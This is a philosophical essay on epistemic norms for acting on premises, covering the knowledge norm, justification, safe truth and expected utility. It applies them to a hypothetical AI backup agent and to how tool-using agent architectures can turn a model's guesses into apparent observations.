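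Williamson has another way to explain the excuse. He derives two further norms from any basic one: be disposed to comply with it, and do what someone with that disposition would do in your situation. A surgeon disposed to give the right drug would read the label and trust it rather than grab the nearest bottle. This separates the two surgeons without mentioning justification. Williamson denies that meeting the second derived norm is enough for justification, and gives the example of Connie, who is disposed to avoid contradictions. A device scrambles her working memory and leads her to believe that 179 both is and isn't prime. She believes what someone with her good disposition would believe under the scrambler, but nobody would call her belief justified. A defender of justification can reply that a justified believer has to *exercise* the good disposition, as the careful surgeon does and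 as the device prevents Connie from doing.

Brown objects that Williamson's account also excuses some people who believe things recklessly. The debate continues, and *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms* (Larrauri Pertierra, 2026) modifies the account to answer the objection that "excuse" is too coarse a category to distinguish the ways a belief can be good or bad.

Cohen and Comesaña seem right that we can't tell good excuses from bad ones without considering the person's grounds, or something very close to them. But Williamson could accept this and still hold that the norm requires knowledge. Littlejohn (2016), in *Objectivism and Subjectivism in Epistemology*, gives a reason to think that an excusable mistake can be more than bad luck. Suppose you punish Agnes on strong evidence and later discover that somebody had framed her. You have a special duty to make it up to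 her, which you wouldn't have for every harm you happened to cause. Littlejohn concludes that you wronged Agnes, although you were not to blame. In his view, blame is only one part of moral assessment.

### When there seems to be nothing to excuse

The surgeon's excuse is easy to accept because a patient has died. In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, Brown tests the knowledge norm with Gettier cases in which nothing goes wrong. In one, a woman is meeting her partner for lunch at one o'clock. She checks the train website, sees an express at 12.20 and leaves the office at noon. A hacker has replaced the timetables with last season's, but the 12.20 express is in both versions, so she arrives on time. Her premise was justified and true, but it wasn't knowledge. Even after learning about the hacker, her partner would be unlikely to tell her that she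 shouldn't have relied on the train.

Henning lists Igor Douven and Kvanvig among those who think that people in such cases need no excuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both have proposed weaker norms for assertion. Douven requires a claim to be rationally credible, and Kvanvig requires the speaker to believe it with justification. Mikkel Gerken argues similarly about action, using cases where the premises are justified but false, and has criticised the appeal to excuses as ad hoc.

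Brown considers two defenses of the knowledge norm. One is that we are confusing the woman's reasoning with her action, which turned out well. The other is that we are confusing proper reasoning with blamelessness. Brown replies that the reasoning still seems proper even after we draw these distinctions.

Her other example supports this. A couple leave lists of urgently needed shopping on the kitchen table. The man finds a list with potatoes on it, goes to the shop and comes back with only beer. In fact his children had written the list as a game, though the family really was out of potatoes. He can't defend himself by saying that he had only a justified true belief that they needed potatoes. It seems he *should* have relied on that premise, but if the knowledge norm is correct, doing so would have been improper.

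Hawthorne and Stanley have a partial answer, because they allow people to act on known probabilities. The man knew that a list on the table included potatoes, which made it likely that the family needed some, and he could have bought them for that reason. The woman could have acted on the fact that the website listed the train. So both could have done the right thing while relying only on what they knew. But that doesn't show it was wrong to take the train for granted, as most of us would.

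Brown also questions the conversational evidence for the knowledge norm, such as the fact that we criticise people by telling them they didn't know something. I may defend giving Alison the biggest portion of stew by pointing out that she is training for a marathon, but that doesn't make marathon training a general requirement for big portions. We also defend actions by citing grounds weaker than knowledge, such as what the timetable showed.

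The frozen status page has the same structure as the hacked timetable, but we may react to it differently. Many operators would complain that the agent shouldn't have deleted anything based on a status page, even though the backup was complete. This complaint could be about justification, since a status page may be too weak a ground for an action that nobody can undo. It therefore doesn't necessarily support safe truth, though it may seem to at first.

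### The frozen lake

The argument from sameness is that we should judge two agents' premises alike if they have the same evidence and reason in the same way. One version appears in an argument for defining knowledge as justified belief, without requiring truth. In it, Chris is a guide who has taken groups across the same lake every February for twenty years. It has been well below freezing for weeks, and other people have crossed recently without trouble. At 2.55 one afternoon, Chris tells a fellow guide that he knows the ice is safe to cross. He leads his group over safely, but the ice has a hidden flaw, and on the way back half an hour later it cracks and somebody falls in.

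Chris could make the same checks and have the same experience on a second lake, where the ice is sound. He couldn't tell the two situations apart. If he has knowledge only on the sound lake, the difference comes from a fact he had no way of discovering. The conclusion of the argument is that truth adds nothing to the assessment of his belief at the time, and that knowledge can never be more than justified belief.

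If Chris's premise is that the ice will hold his group, it is true on the way out and false on the way back. On the way out it is also unsafe in the philosophers' sense, because somebody could easily have stepped a little further to the left and made it false. If his premise is that the ice has no dangerous flaw, it is false all along. Either way, his grounds stay the same until the ice cracks, and it would be hard to call him careless.

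That is a good case for calling Chris justified, but it doesn't show that truth is irrelevant to how we assess his belief. To show that, the argument needs the principle that an assessment can depend only on what Chris can tell, which externalists deny. We already break this principle when we say that on the sound lake Chris is right that the ice has no flaw and on the other he is wrong, although he can't tell which lake he is on. An externalist may also deny that his evidence is the same on both lakes. Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what they know, so Chris might have more evidence on the sound lake, even though the two look identical to him.

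Even if knowledge requires truth, we can be confident of having it beforehand. The supporting argument that we almost never could be rests on confusing meeting a condition with verifying that one has met it. If Chris is rightly 99.9% confident that the ice is sound, he can be just as confident that his belief is true, so requiring truth adds no new doubt.

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends sameness more formally. He argues that if two propositions seem the same to a perfectly rational person in every relevant respect, that person will be equally confident of both, and that the two are then equally justified. Littlejohn rejects the step from confidence to justification. You should be more confident that a lottery ticket will lose than that a newspaper has reported a result correctly, but he thinks you may outright believe only the newspaper's report. He concedes that someone on Huemer's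 side can accept this and still hold that justification depends only on how things seem, but he thinks that claim then needs its own argument.

Even if sameness holds for justification, it concerns a guide on the ice at 2.55. The company that employs him, by contrast, can drill test holes, compare lakes and check how often "it has been cold and others have crossed" leads its guides onto bad ice. A developer choosing between two status tools is in much the same position as the company. The agent read the same word before every deletion, and if it had also seen the same records of past success, it was equally justified with either tool. But the developer still has an excellent reason to prefer the live tool, because the dead one led to many more lost files once the watcher was gone.

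### Henning's two problems

Henning thinks the usual standards can make people attend to the wrong things. He calls one of his objections *negative bootstrapping*. Philosophers use "bootstrapping" for creating a reason out of nothing, just by believing you have one. Henning's example of the friend in trouble shows the reverse, since the man would get rid of his reason to help just by refusing to believe it. The objection applies to any standard that lets people rely only on what they believe, including justified belief and safe belief. A defender of justification could respond by requiring only that good evidence be available, whether or not the agent has formed the belief.

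That change doesn't help with the other objection, *level confusion*, a term Henning takes from William Alston. Suppose the man does believe that his friend is in trouble, and a philosopher asks whether he is sure that he knows this. To answer, the man might have to defend fallibilism, roughly the view that one can know something without ruling out every possible error. He may stay convinced that his friend needs help but come to doubt that he *knows* it. If secondary propriety requires grounds for thinking that he knows, it would now be reasonable for him to stay at home because he lacks an argument about what counts as knowledge.

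The same thing happens with both standards for an agent's premises. If the standard is justification, the agent also needs grounds for thinking its grounds are good enough. If the standard is safe truth, the agent might have to defend how it describes its method and which cases it counts as nearby. It could then leave the disk full because it can't solve this problem, known as the generality problem. Some questions about grounds are still relevant. For example, if the agent learns that the status page has stopped refreshing, the backup is less likely to be complete, given what the agent knows.

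Henning explains the difference with a condition he calls *Transparency*, which says that anything that counts against relying on p should do so because it counts against p's being true. Safe truth fails this test. Suppose the agent learns about the update that an engineer cancelled just in time. This may suggest that its premise was unsafe, but it doesn't make tonight's backup any less likely to be complete.

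Henning proposes instead:

*Rely on p only if it must be that p.*

We often criticise people in these terms, for example by telling someone not to go to the pub without calling first because their friend might not be there. Henning needs a meaning for "must" that doesn't turn this back into a claim about knowledge, and one account he draws on is Seth Yalcin's. Let s be the set of possible worlds that a body of information leaves open. Then

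"it must be that p" holds relative to s if and only if p is true in every world in s.

To find out whether it must be that p, you check whether p is true in every open possibility. You don't have to ask what anybody knows or believes. The result depends only on s, the set of open possibilities, so if it must be that p, then it must be that it must be that p. Asking whether you have complied with the norm therefore raises no new question, and there is no distinction between primary and secondary propriety for someone deciding what to do.

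Emily is late for a concert and can't remember turning off the stove, which she sometimes leaves on. Given her information, it might be on, so she goes home. An onlooker who can see that the stove is off can judge both that she should have relied on it being off and that going back was reasonable.

Henning's norm is closer to justification than to safe truth, because he stipulates that "must" doesn't guarantee truth. An agent with a trustworthy but wrong report may properly delete the files relative to its own information, but not relative to that of an engineer who has spotted the fault. The proposal depends heavily on which possibilities the information leaves open. If an agent knows only that most backups finish, tonight's might not have finished. But a live tool can fail too, and if every small chance of failure leaves a possibility open, the agent can never properly delete anything.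 Defenders of safety have the same difficulty deciding which cases are nearby.

### Guiding, blaming and certifying

*Knowledge and practical reason* distinguishes between judging an agent proper and judging her character traits, beliefs, reasoning or actions proper, and argues that our intuitions about the knowledge norm may reflect any of these judgements. For AI agents, it is also useful to separate three uses of a standard. It can guide the agent while it decides, help us assign blame afterwards, or help somebody outside the system certify that the agent is fit for use.

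| Argument | Guiding the agent | Assigning blame | Certifying the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Favours justification, as a matter of degree | Favours it indirectly | Little force: a certifier can use logs and tests |
| Fairness (the surgeon) | Little force | Favours justification strongly | Little force: the labels were still wrong |
| Sameness (the lake) | Favours the same advice on the same information | Favours justification | Little force: a certifier needs to tell the lakes apart |
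| Gettier cases (the train) | Favours relying on the timetable | No excuse seems necessary | Little force: the website still needs fixing |
| Henning's two problems | Count against both standards | Count against secondary propriety | Little force: a certifier should ask about methods |

The case for justification is strongest when we want to assign blame, but that is also the purpose that suits software least. Littlejohn thinks that only thinkers we can hold accountable have justified or unjustified beliefs. In his view, cats and dogs know things, but we can't call their beliefs justified. If the backup agent isn't accountable either, the surgeon case applies mainly to people, such as the developer who chose the status tool or the operator who approved the deletion. We can ask whether they had good grounds for trusting the agent.

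Williamson, in *Non-Modal Normativity and Norms of Belief*, offers a way to assess beliefs without blaming anyone. He treats a norm of belief as a test for defects, in a broadly functional sense of "defect" that applies even to animals and very young children. A belief passes the truth norm if it is true, the knowledge norm if it is knowledge, and the evidence norm if the believer has good evidence for it. This suits certification much better, since an inspector can call a premise defective without accusing the agent of anything. But an agent that forms no beliefs passes all three norms trivially. For example, an agent that never concluded that a backup was complete would have no defective premises about it, but would never free any disk space. A certifier therefore also has to check that the agent gets its work done.

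A hospital that clears the surgeon of blame still has to find out how somebody could switch the labels. It needs to know how easily a careful surgeon there could give the wrong drug, which is much closer to safety than to justification. But investigators can't observe nearby cases directly. They have to rely on records, inspections and tests, and they need good grounds for concluding that the system is safe. Those grounds can mislead them too, as they would mislead a certifier who tested the backup agent without knowing about the watcher.

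## Could probabilities and stakes replace both standards?

Safe truth and justification are both tests of which premises an agent may take as given. A decision theorist might object that the agent doesn't have to take anything as given. It could instead assign a credence to each possibility and choose the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. *Knowledge and Action* describes this as a standard picture on which knowledge has nothing to do with rational action. An everyday example offers some support for this picture. Schulz (2022), in *Partial Reliance*, reports Stephen Schiffer's objection to the knowledge norm that we can be quite rational in taking an umbrella because we have a credence of 0.4 that it will rain. On this picture, the backup agent needs only good probabilities and a good estimate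 of what it could gain or lose.

### When to delete and when to check

Let c be the agent's credence that the backup is complete. Deleting the originals gains g if the backup is complete and loses L if it isn't, while leaving them alone gains and loses nothing. The expected utility of deleting is

cg − (1 − c)L,

which is greater than zero when

c > L / (L + g).

If freeing the disk is worth 20 units and a wrong deletion loses 50, deleting is better than doing nothing once the agent's credence passes 0.71. If a wrong deletion loses 1,000, the agent needs a credence above 0.98.

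The agent can usually also check the backup before deleting. Suppose its credence that the backup is complete is 0.99, and it loses 1 unit of value by running a perfect check. An agent that checks loses that unit whatever it finds, and deletes only if the backup is complete.

| Cost of a wrong deletion | Credence needed to prefer deleting to doing nothing | Expected utility of deleting now | Expected utility of checking first |
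|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.714 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.980 | 9.8 | 18.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.996 | −30.2 | 18.8 |

Checking first is better than deleting now when 0.01 × L is more than 1, which means the loss from a wrong deletion, L, is more than 100. The gain g doesn't affect this comparison, because the agent gets it on the same nights either way. When L is 1,000, the agent's credence is high enough to make deleting better than doing nothing, but the agent should still check first.

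This method also gives a sensible way to decide whether an imperfect check is worth using. Suppose each use of the live status tool lowers utility by 1 unit. Over 1,000 runs the loss is 1,000 units, and the tool's 10 false alarms add another 200 because the agent fails to free disk space. The tool catches 9 failed backups, so it is worth using only if a wrong deletion lowers utility by more than about 133 units. The stuck tool catches nothing, so it is never worth using. Expected utility therefore handles the stuck tool better than safety does, provided somebody knows how many failures the tool catches.

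The first two rows of the table challenge both of our standards. In both rows, the agent has the same belief, formed in the same way and on the same grounds, and the belief is true in the same nearby cases. So it is a safe truth in both rows or in neither, and the same goes for justification. Yet the agent can take the backup's completeness as given when the loss from a mistake is 50, and should check when the loss is 1,000.

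### Can high stakes take knowledge away?

The knowledge norm has the same problem, as Baron Reed showed with an imaginary quiz on Roman history. You get a jelly bean for each right answer, an extremely painful electric shock for each wrong one, and nothing for keeping quiet. You know that Julius Caesar was born in 100 BC, though you aren't absolutely certain. Heil values the jelly bean at 1 and the shock at −1,000, so you would need a credence above 0.999 to answer. But Hawthorne and Stanley favour giving everything you know a probability of 1. The probability of a shock is then zero, so you should answer.

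You could avoid this result by saying that you don't know the date while the shock is a threat. *Pragmatic encroachment* is the view that two people with equally strong evidence can differ in what they know because their stakes differ. In *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath (2019) argue for it from the idea that if you know something, you can rely on it. How much evidence you need before you can rely on something may depend on the stakes, so whether you know it can depend on them too. The argument assumes that we can know things without being certain of them. Fantl and McGrath say they would happily give up the conclusion if they could defend the view that knowledge requires certainty. They also deny that higher stakes *always* make it harder to know.

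Charity Anderson and Hawthorne object that what people lose by being cautious would affect what they know as well. In one of their cases, Jones can't count on his bank being open on Saturday. Then he learns that going on Friday would mean missing his son's birthday party. It would be bizarre if this news gave him knowledge of the bank's opening hours. The backup agent could be in a similar position. Suppose a wrong deletion loses 1,000 units of utility, and the loss from a check rises from 1 unit to 20. The expected utility of checking first falls to −0.2, while that of deleting at once stays at 9.8. The agent should therefore delete without checking, though it has learned nothing about the backup.

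Fantl and McGrath reply that relying on a proposition involves more than doing what would be best if it were true. Jones may decide to go on Saturday, but he can't treat it as settled that the bank will be open. This seems right, and it applies to the agent too. The agent is gambling that the backup is complete without having settled that it is. The view still has some odd results. Fantl and McGrath accept that you can stop knowing that the bank is open on Saturday by hearing that you must deposit a cheque before Sunday, and they allow that being offered a free chance to check might have the same effect. They point out that more traditional theories also let people gain and lose knowledge quickly, for example when damaging emails about a politician turn out to be forgeries.

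In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) accepts the result about free checks. He holds that if you know something isn't the case, you may ignore that possibility when you compare your options. Anisa, who has read that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415, plays a game in which she picks one of two sentences and wins $50 if she correctly says whether it is true. One sentence says that two plus two equals four, and the other says that the battle was in 1415. She should obviously pick the arithmetic. But if she could ignore the possibility that the date was wrong, both sentences would be equally good choices. Weatherson concludes that she doesn't know the date while playing, although she knew it before.

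Only $50 is at stake, but Anisa can avoid the risk without giving anything up, and that decides the case. The same reasoning implies that the backup agent doesn't know the backup is complete whenever it could check without giving anything up, even if the files are almost worthless. To find out whether the agent knew, an investigator would then have to find out what it would have given up by checking that night. That information is useful for judging the agent's decision, but it is strange to need it to judge what the agent knew.

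### Does the agent need to know that it knows?

Williamson offers a different explanation, in which the stakes don't affect whether the agent knows. Suppose the agent barely knows that the backup is complete, whether the loss from a mistake would be 50 or 1,000. In both cases, it doesn't know *that it knows*, because it is too close to the boundary between knowing and not knowing. Complaining about this would be pedantic when little is at stake, but when a lot is at stake, the agent should ask itself whether its premise is fit to use, and it can't properly answer yes.

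The most detailed criticism comes from Gao's *Against the iterated knowledge account of high-stakes cases*. Gao imagines Mary and John, who are carrying an organ to a transplant patient in Chicago. At the airport they overhear a passenger reading from his itinerary that a flight stops in Chicago, and they rely on this without checking. The itinerary is correct. If Williamson is right, their premise was proper and they were merely imprudent. Gao objects that we don't seem to make these two judgements. We can easily say that a driver who moves off at a green light without looking obeyed the law but was reckless, whereas our verdict on Mary and John is simply negative. This objection has some force, but we may not be very good at telling how many judgements go into a single reaction.

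Gao also argues that knowing that you know is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting properly when the stakes are high. Keith read the bank's opening hours a minute ago and confirmed them with the staff, so nobody would blame him for not asking whether he knows that he knows them. A pilot who has to land on a river after the engines fail shouldn't stop to ask. But you might know that you know a simple tautology, and know that too, and so on without limit, and it would still seem reckless to bet on it if the stakes were high enough. Gao concludes that proper action depends on the strength of your grounds for the proposition itself.

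This is the most persuasive of the objections, especially for software. An agent that is about to delete files can write several pages on whether it knows the backup is complete without learning anything more about the disk, while a second query to the backup service might reveal a missing file. Williamson could say that an agent with stronger grounds is also more likely to be in a position to know that it knows. But then the stronger grounds alone seem to explain why the agent is better placed to act.

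The remaining objection is about blame. Williamson's argument shows only that the belief "I know this" can be unsafe, and an unsafe belief can be reasonable. Gao describes an investor whose risk grows too slowly for her to notice from hour to hour. At some point she still knows that her investment isn't risky, but she is so close to losing this knowledge that she doesn't know she has it. It would be unfair to call her imprudent for not selling then. If we blame people who take things for granted when the stakes are high, it must be because they couldn't *reasonably* think they knew enough.

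### A safety standard that varies with the stakes

We could instead make safety stricter as the loss from a mistake grows. The working definition requires a premise to be true in "all or nearly all" nearby cases, and we can use the loss to set what counts as nearly all. If a perfect check has cost k and a mistake causes loss L, we might allow the belief to be false in at most a share k/L of the nearby cases where the agent holds it. With k at 1, this allows errors in 2% of those cases when the loss is 50 and in 0.1% when it is 1,000. The stuck tool misleads the agent in 1% of cases, so it is good enough when the loss is 50 but not when it is 1,000. The live tool misleads the agent in 1 of 981 cases, just over 0.1%, so it narrowly fails when the loss is 1,000.

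This rule is the earlier calculation about checking, with frequencies across nearby cases in place of credences. The strict version of safety allows no errors, so it can't use this rule. It would instead have to widen the range of nearby cases when more is at stake. Schulz makes a similar proposal about knowledge, which Heil discusses, that the higher the stakes, the safer your knowledge has to be before you can rely on it.

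Heil objects that this demands too much of premises that hardly matter. Ronda is choosing between a beautiful campsite and a dull one near home. She has a list of 100 things she thinks she packed while she was tired last night, and she is much surer that she turned on the machine that feeds her cat. If the machine is off and she goes to the beautiful site, the cat will die, at a cost of 5,000. Because the stakes are high, she has to judge everything by a demanding standard, which gives each item a probability of only 0.7 of being in the bag and the machine a probability of 0.99 of being on. At the beautiful site each item is worth 15 if she has packed it and −20 if she hasn't. Near home the values are 10 and −5, and she can look in on the cat. The expected utilities are

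beautiful site: 100 × (0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 20) − 0.01 × 5,000 = 400

site near home: 100 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5) = 550.

So Ronda should choose the dull site, because the danger to her cat has made her worry about her coffee. If she took the packing for granted and kept only the doubt about the machine, the beautiful site would come out ahead, 1,450 to 1,000.

The obvious repair is to set the standard for each premise according to what would happen if it were false. The backup agent would then need much better grounds for "the backup is complete" than for "the log folder is named after today's date". But setting these standards requires estimating the losses from acting on false premises, which is already much of an expected-utility calculation.

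*The epistemic significance of modal factors* (Newton, 2020) describes another way safety can change with the situation. Some philosophers think that which cases count as close depends partly on what people are talking about. Suppose a woman believes that her bank will be open tomorrow, a Saturday, and her wife remarks that banks sometimes change their hours. The remark can make the belief unsafe, because the case in which the bank has changed its hours may now count as close. The usual version of the story also gives the couple a mortgage payment due, but on this account the remark is what changes the belief's safety. This would be a poor way to protect files, because an agent's premise could become unsafe when somebody mentioned frozen status pages in its instructions, yet remain safe when nobody had mentioned that the files were irreplaceable.

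### Fassio's alternative

Fassio (2017), in *Is there an epistemic norm of practical reasoning?*, denies that acting on a premise has an epistemic norm of its own. The basic norm is about reasons, which are facts. Roughly, you should use a proposition as a premise if it really is a reason for or against what you are considering. When we complain that somebody didn't know the proposition, we are criticising how they went about following this norm. Similarly, we can criticise someone who kept a promise by accident for making no effort to keep it, without supposing that a second norm requires the effort.

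On this account, something like safety is a test of the means an agent uses. Fassio counts means as good if they lead to compliance in the closest possible worlds, though not necessarily in all similar ones, and adds that we judge them more strictly when compliance is especially important. This explains the backup example well. The agent should rely on the premise that the backup is complete only if that premise is true, and how bad a mistake would be determines how much trouble the agent should take to check. Neither the agent's knowledge nor the meaning of "safe" has to change with the value of the files.

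The drawback is that an agent that trusts a frozen status page and happens to be right still complies with the basic norm. Fassio can say only that it complied by bad means, whereas supporters of a knowledge norm will want to say that it broke a rule. An engineer may not care which description is correct, since either way the status page should be replaced.

### Why an agent still needs premises

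Even an agent that maximises expected utility can't take every possibility into account. Twenty uncertain yes-or-no premises give more than a million combinations, even before considering how the risks add up over the steps of a plan. *Outright belief* argues that decision theory requires agents to treat some propositions as certain when they make decisions, although no finite agent could be fully justified in being certain of them. The paper distinguishes the credences that reflect how much justification an agent has from the credences the agent acts on. On its account, believing something outright means being stably disposed to give it a credence of 1 for normal practical purposes.

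Adding "none of the above" to every list of possibilities doesn't avoid this, as Weatherson shows with the example of planning a party for the Super Bowl, the final of a league of 32 American football teams. The planner can consider what would happen if each team won, but "none of the above" covers very different outcomes. The party would be a disaster if the league had cancelled the game, and a great success if a new team had joined and won. Without some idea of how likely these are, the planner can't put any sensible value on "none of the above".

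So we have to ignore some possibilities, and Weatherson's examples show that we can't use a fixed probability to decide which. We ignore a 1 in 500 chance of a shower when we plan a sunny day out, but about one house in 500 has a fire each year, and it would be absurd to ignore that when buying insurance. The agent can sometimes avoid the choice by relying on a premise while preparing for it to be false. Heil gives the example of a pilot who lands an old plane in fog by its altimeter, but watches for signs of a fault and has another altimeter on her phone. The backup agent could move the originals to another disk for a week before deleting them. If that reduced the loss from a mistake from 1,000 to 50, a credence of 0.99 would be enough to go ahead without a check.

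Credences also rest on premises. In *Knowledge and Action*, a driver at a fork thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the restaurant is on the left, because three of the five people she asked said so. She takes for granted that she asked five people. The backup agent's 0.99 might come from a log in which 990 of the last 1,000 backups were complete, and the agent would be taking the log as given. An agent can update its credences on uncertain evidence, but Weatherson doubts that anyone ever learns the exact probability of one thing without learning something else for certain.

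Suppose the stuck tool had written that log. It would show 1,000 complete backups out of 1,000, and the agent might raise its credence to 0.9999. Since a wrong deletion would lose 1,000 units, the agent would expect a check to save only 0.1 units. A check takes 1 unit, so the agent would skip it. If one backup in 100 really fails, a perfect check would save 10 units a night on average. The agent's arithmetic would be correct, but to see why 0.9999 was too high, we would have to ask what grounds the agent had for trusting the log and how easily the log could have been false.

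## How does justification work and fail inside a tool-using agent?

A broken tool's log could give the backup agent a credence of 0.9999 on poor grounds. An agent gets most of its grounds as text, and the program that runs the model labels each piece by how it reached the model. These labels can make a guess look like a reading from the disk.

### How a guess becomes a tool result

Suppose the agent's notes show that tonight's backup job started on time, and the agent writes that the backup is probably complete. One of its tools is called "backup expert", so it sends the tool this sentence and asks for an opinion. The tool is a second language model with no access to the disk, but it replies that the backup is complete. The program adds the reply to the agent's text as a tool result, in the same format as a reading from the backup service. The agent then drops the word "probably" and deletes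 the originals.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common agent programs make this kind of mistake by design. In their account, a proposition has *warrant* if a chain of acceptable inferences connects it to observations:

warrant(p) = ⟨O, I⟩,

where O is the set of observations behind p, and I is the set of inference rules that lead from O to p. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule that somebody has validated independently, such as a verified algorithm. *Semantic laundering* happens when a weakly warranted proposition crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and comes out with strong warrant although no step has added any. In the example, O contains the job's start time before the call and nothing more after it. By their own definition the warrant can't have grown, so what has really grown is the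 status that the program gives the proposition.

They describe laundering as a Gettier problem built into the architecture. The comparison fits if the backup happens to be complete. If it isn't, the agent has a false premise, and perhaps only a label that looked like a justification for it.

As a remedy, they sort tools into three classes. An *observer*, such as a sensor or a database query, reports the state of the world. A *computation* tool, such as one that sorts a list of files, transforms observations by fixed rules. A *generator*, such as any language model, produces new propositions. The program may treat the results of observers and computation tools as observations, but it should treat a generator's answer as weakly warranted no matter how it receives that answer.

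This would stop the "backup expert", but it wouldn't help with the frozen status page or the stuck tool. Both count as observers because of the job they are supposed to do, and the agent can't tell from the label whether they are doing it. The classes also fit some tools badly. If a tool queries the disk and then has a language model summarise the result, the summary comes from a generator but may still contain a good observation.

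### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar's main result is that an agent will inevitably justify some of its claims in a circle, given three assumptions:

1. The program treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as interchangeable members of one set of propositions, P.
2. It accepts tool results as observations, whatever kind of tool produced them.
3. A function A gives each proposition a status (the agent may assert it, assert it conditionally or refuse to assert it), and statements from language models can influence that status.

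Romanchuk and Bondar's proof starts with an agent that produces a proposition p₁. A tool passes p₁ to a second model, which returns p₂. The program accepts p₂ as an observation and uses it in working out A(p₁), the status of p₁. But p₂ is the same type of proposition as p₁, and the same kind of process produced both. They conclude that propositions help determine their own status, and that a better second model wouldn't change this.

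The proof shows that a claim can influence its own status through another model, but not that the claim is false or that the agent could easily have been wrong about it. The influence can also be useful, since the status of p₁ would fall if the second model outputs that the start time proves nothing. The proof's weakest step is from "the same type" to "the same process". When one witness in court supports another, both produce statements, but we don't say that a witness has vouched for himself.

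Romanchuk and Bondar say that their assumptions describe the dominant design and that other designs are possible. Some recent systems keep a tool's return separate from the program's acceptance of it. In *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, a tool can return a result without the system accepting that the step has succeeded, and only a separate gate can record progress. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a layer that postpones certain actions when the evidence each one requires is missing, up to three times for the same target.

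### When a second opinion is evidence

The "backup expert" received only the agent's sentence, which did not depend on whether tonight's backup had finished, so it would have given the same answer either way. Romanchuk and Bondar are right that such an answer adds nothing, and a more capable model would do no better with the same input.

A second model can help when the agent might misread the evidence. Suppose the agent reads a long log and concludes that it shows a complete backup. Out of 1,000 such conclusions, 900 are right. A second model reads the same log and approves or rejects the conclusion.

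| Second model | Right conclusions approved | Wrong conclusions approved | Share of approved conclusions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own mistakes, in 10% of cases | 810 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 98.8% |
| The same, but also repeats half of the agent's mistakes | 810 of 900 | 55 of 100 | 93.6% |
| Approves whatever the agent concludes | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90% |

In the first two rows, the second model's approval is evidence even though the model has made no new observation. Romanchuk and Bondar would have to say that the warrant is the same in all three rows, because neither O nor I changes. An operator who had measured these rates would be foolish to ignore them. Romanchuk and Bondar sensibly refuse to count confidence or a well-made argument as warrant, but a measured error rate is neither.

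A reliabilist can readily account for the table. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take a broadly reliabilist view of AI outputs, though they note that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs in the way people do. In practice, it is hard to tell which row of the table applies, because two models that learned from similar data may well make similar mistakes.

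### An agent that rejects its own belief

An agent can also check itself. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, imagines an agent that finds a flaw in a software library by sound reasoning. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, without pointing to any particular error. The warning is misleading, but the part of the agent that assesses its own work accepts it. The agent still believes the flaw exists. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing p while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify believing p.

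A designer could give the agent a *veto*, a rule that withdraws any conclusion its self-assessment rejects. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. Some think a credible warning against a belief destroys its justification, so the agent should drop the belief. Michael Titelbaum thinks nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so the agent should drop the misleading self-assessment instead. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the belief and the self-assessment may both be justified, but she also gives the best practical argument for something like the veto. If warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell which ones are wrong, it will do better by always heeding them than by always ignoring them.

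Agolli replies that an artificial agent might be able to tell, in a sense, without its self-assessment reflecting this. The process for deciding whether to keep a conclusion could use an internal signal that isn't available to the self-assessment. Agolli calls such an agent *dissociated*.

Suppose 1,000 conclusions have drawn a warning, and 100 of them came from sound reasoning. An agent scores 1 for keeping a well-founded conclusion, −1 for keeping an ill-founded one, and 0 for giving one up. It scores 0 if it gives them all up and −800 if it keeps them all. If the internal signal is present for 95 of the well-founded conclusions and 45 of the ill-founded ones, an agent that keeps only the conclusions with the signal scores 50. The self-assessment relies on a cue other than this signal, such as the result of a fallible check.

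| What is present | Well-founded | Ill-founded | The agent | Its self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and cue | 38 | 1 | Keeps the conclusion | Approves |
| Signal only | 57 | 44 | Keeps the conclusion | Rejects |
| Cue only | 2 | 19 | Gives it up | Approves |
| Neither | 3 | 836 | Gives it up | Rejects |

Enforcing the self-assessment's veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37, even though the self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. The veto matters only for the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of those. When the two conflict, the agent's belief is right more often than the self-assessment, so enforcing the veto would make the agent worse at distinguishing good reasoning from bad.

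The agent in variant D, which relied on a learned cue, could be damaged in the same way. It can't give any grounds for its premise, so a self-assessment that required grounds would always reject it. If that self-assessment had a veto, the agent could never act on the cue.

However, the result depends on the scoring. Let π be the share of warned conclusions that are well-founded, v the gain from keeping a well-founded one and w the loss from keeping an ill-founded one. Keeping conclusions on the strength of the signal beats giving them all up only if the signal is more than

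(1 − π)w / (πv)

times as likely to accompany a well-founded conclusion as an ill-founded one. In Agolli's example this threshold is 9, and the signal is 19 times as likely. If keeping a conclusion meant deleting files, with a gain of 20 and a loss of 1,000, the threshold would be 450. The backup agent should then not delete on the strength of the signal, however useful the signal is for deciding what to believe.

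Agolli allows that a negative self-assessment can be a good reason to postpone an irreversible action even when it isn't a good reason to give up the belief. Self-assessments also show which conclusions are worth checking. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 with a negative self-assessment are ill-founded, compared with 1 of the 39 with a positive one.

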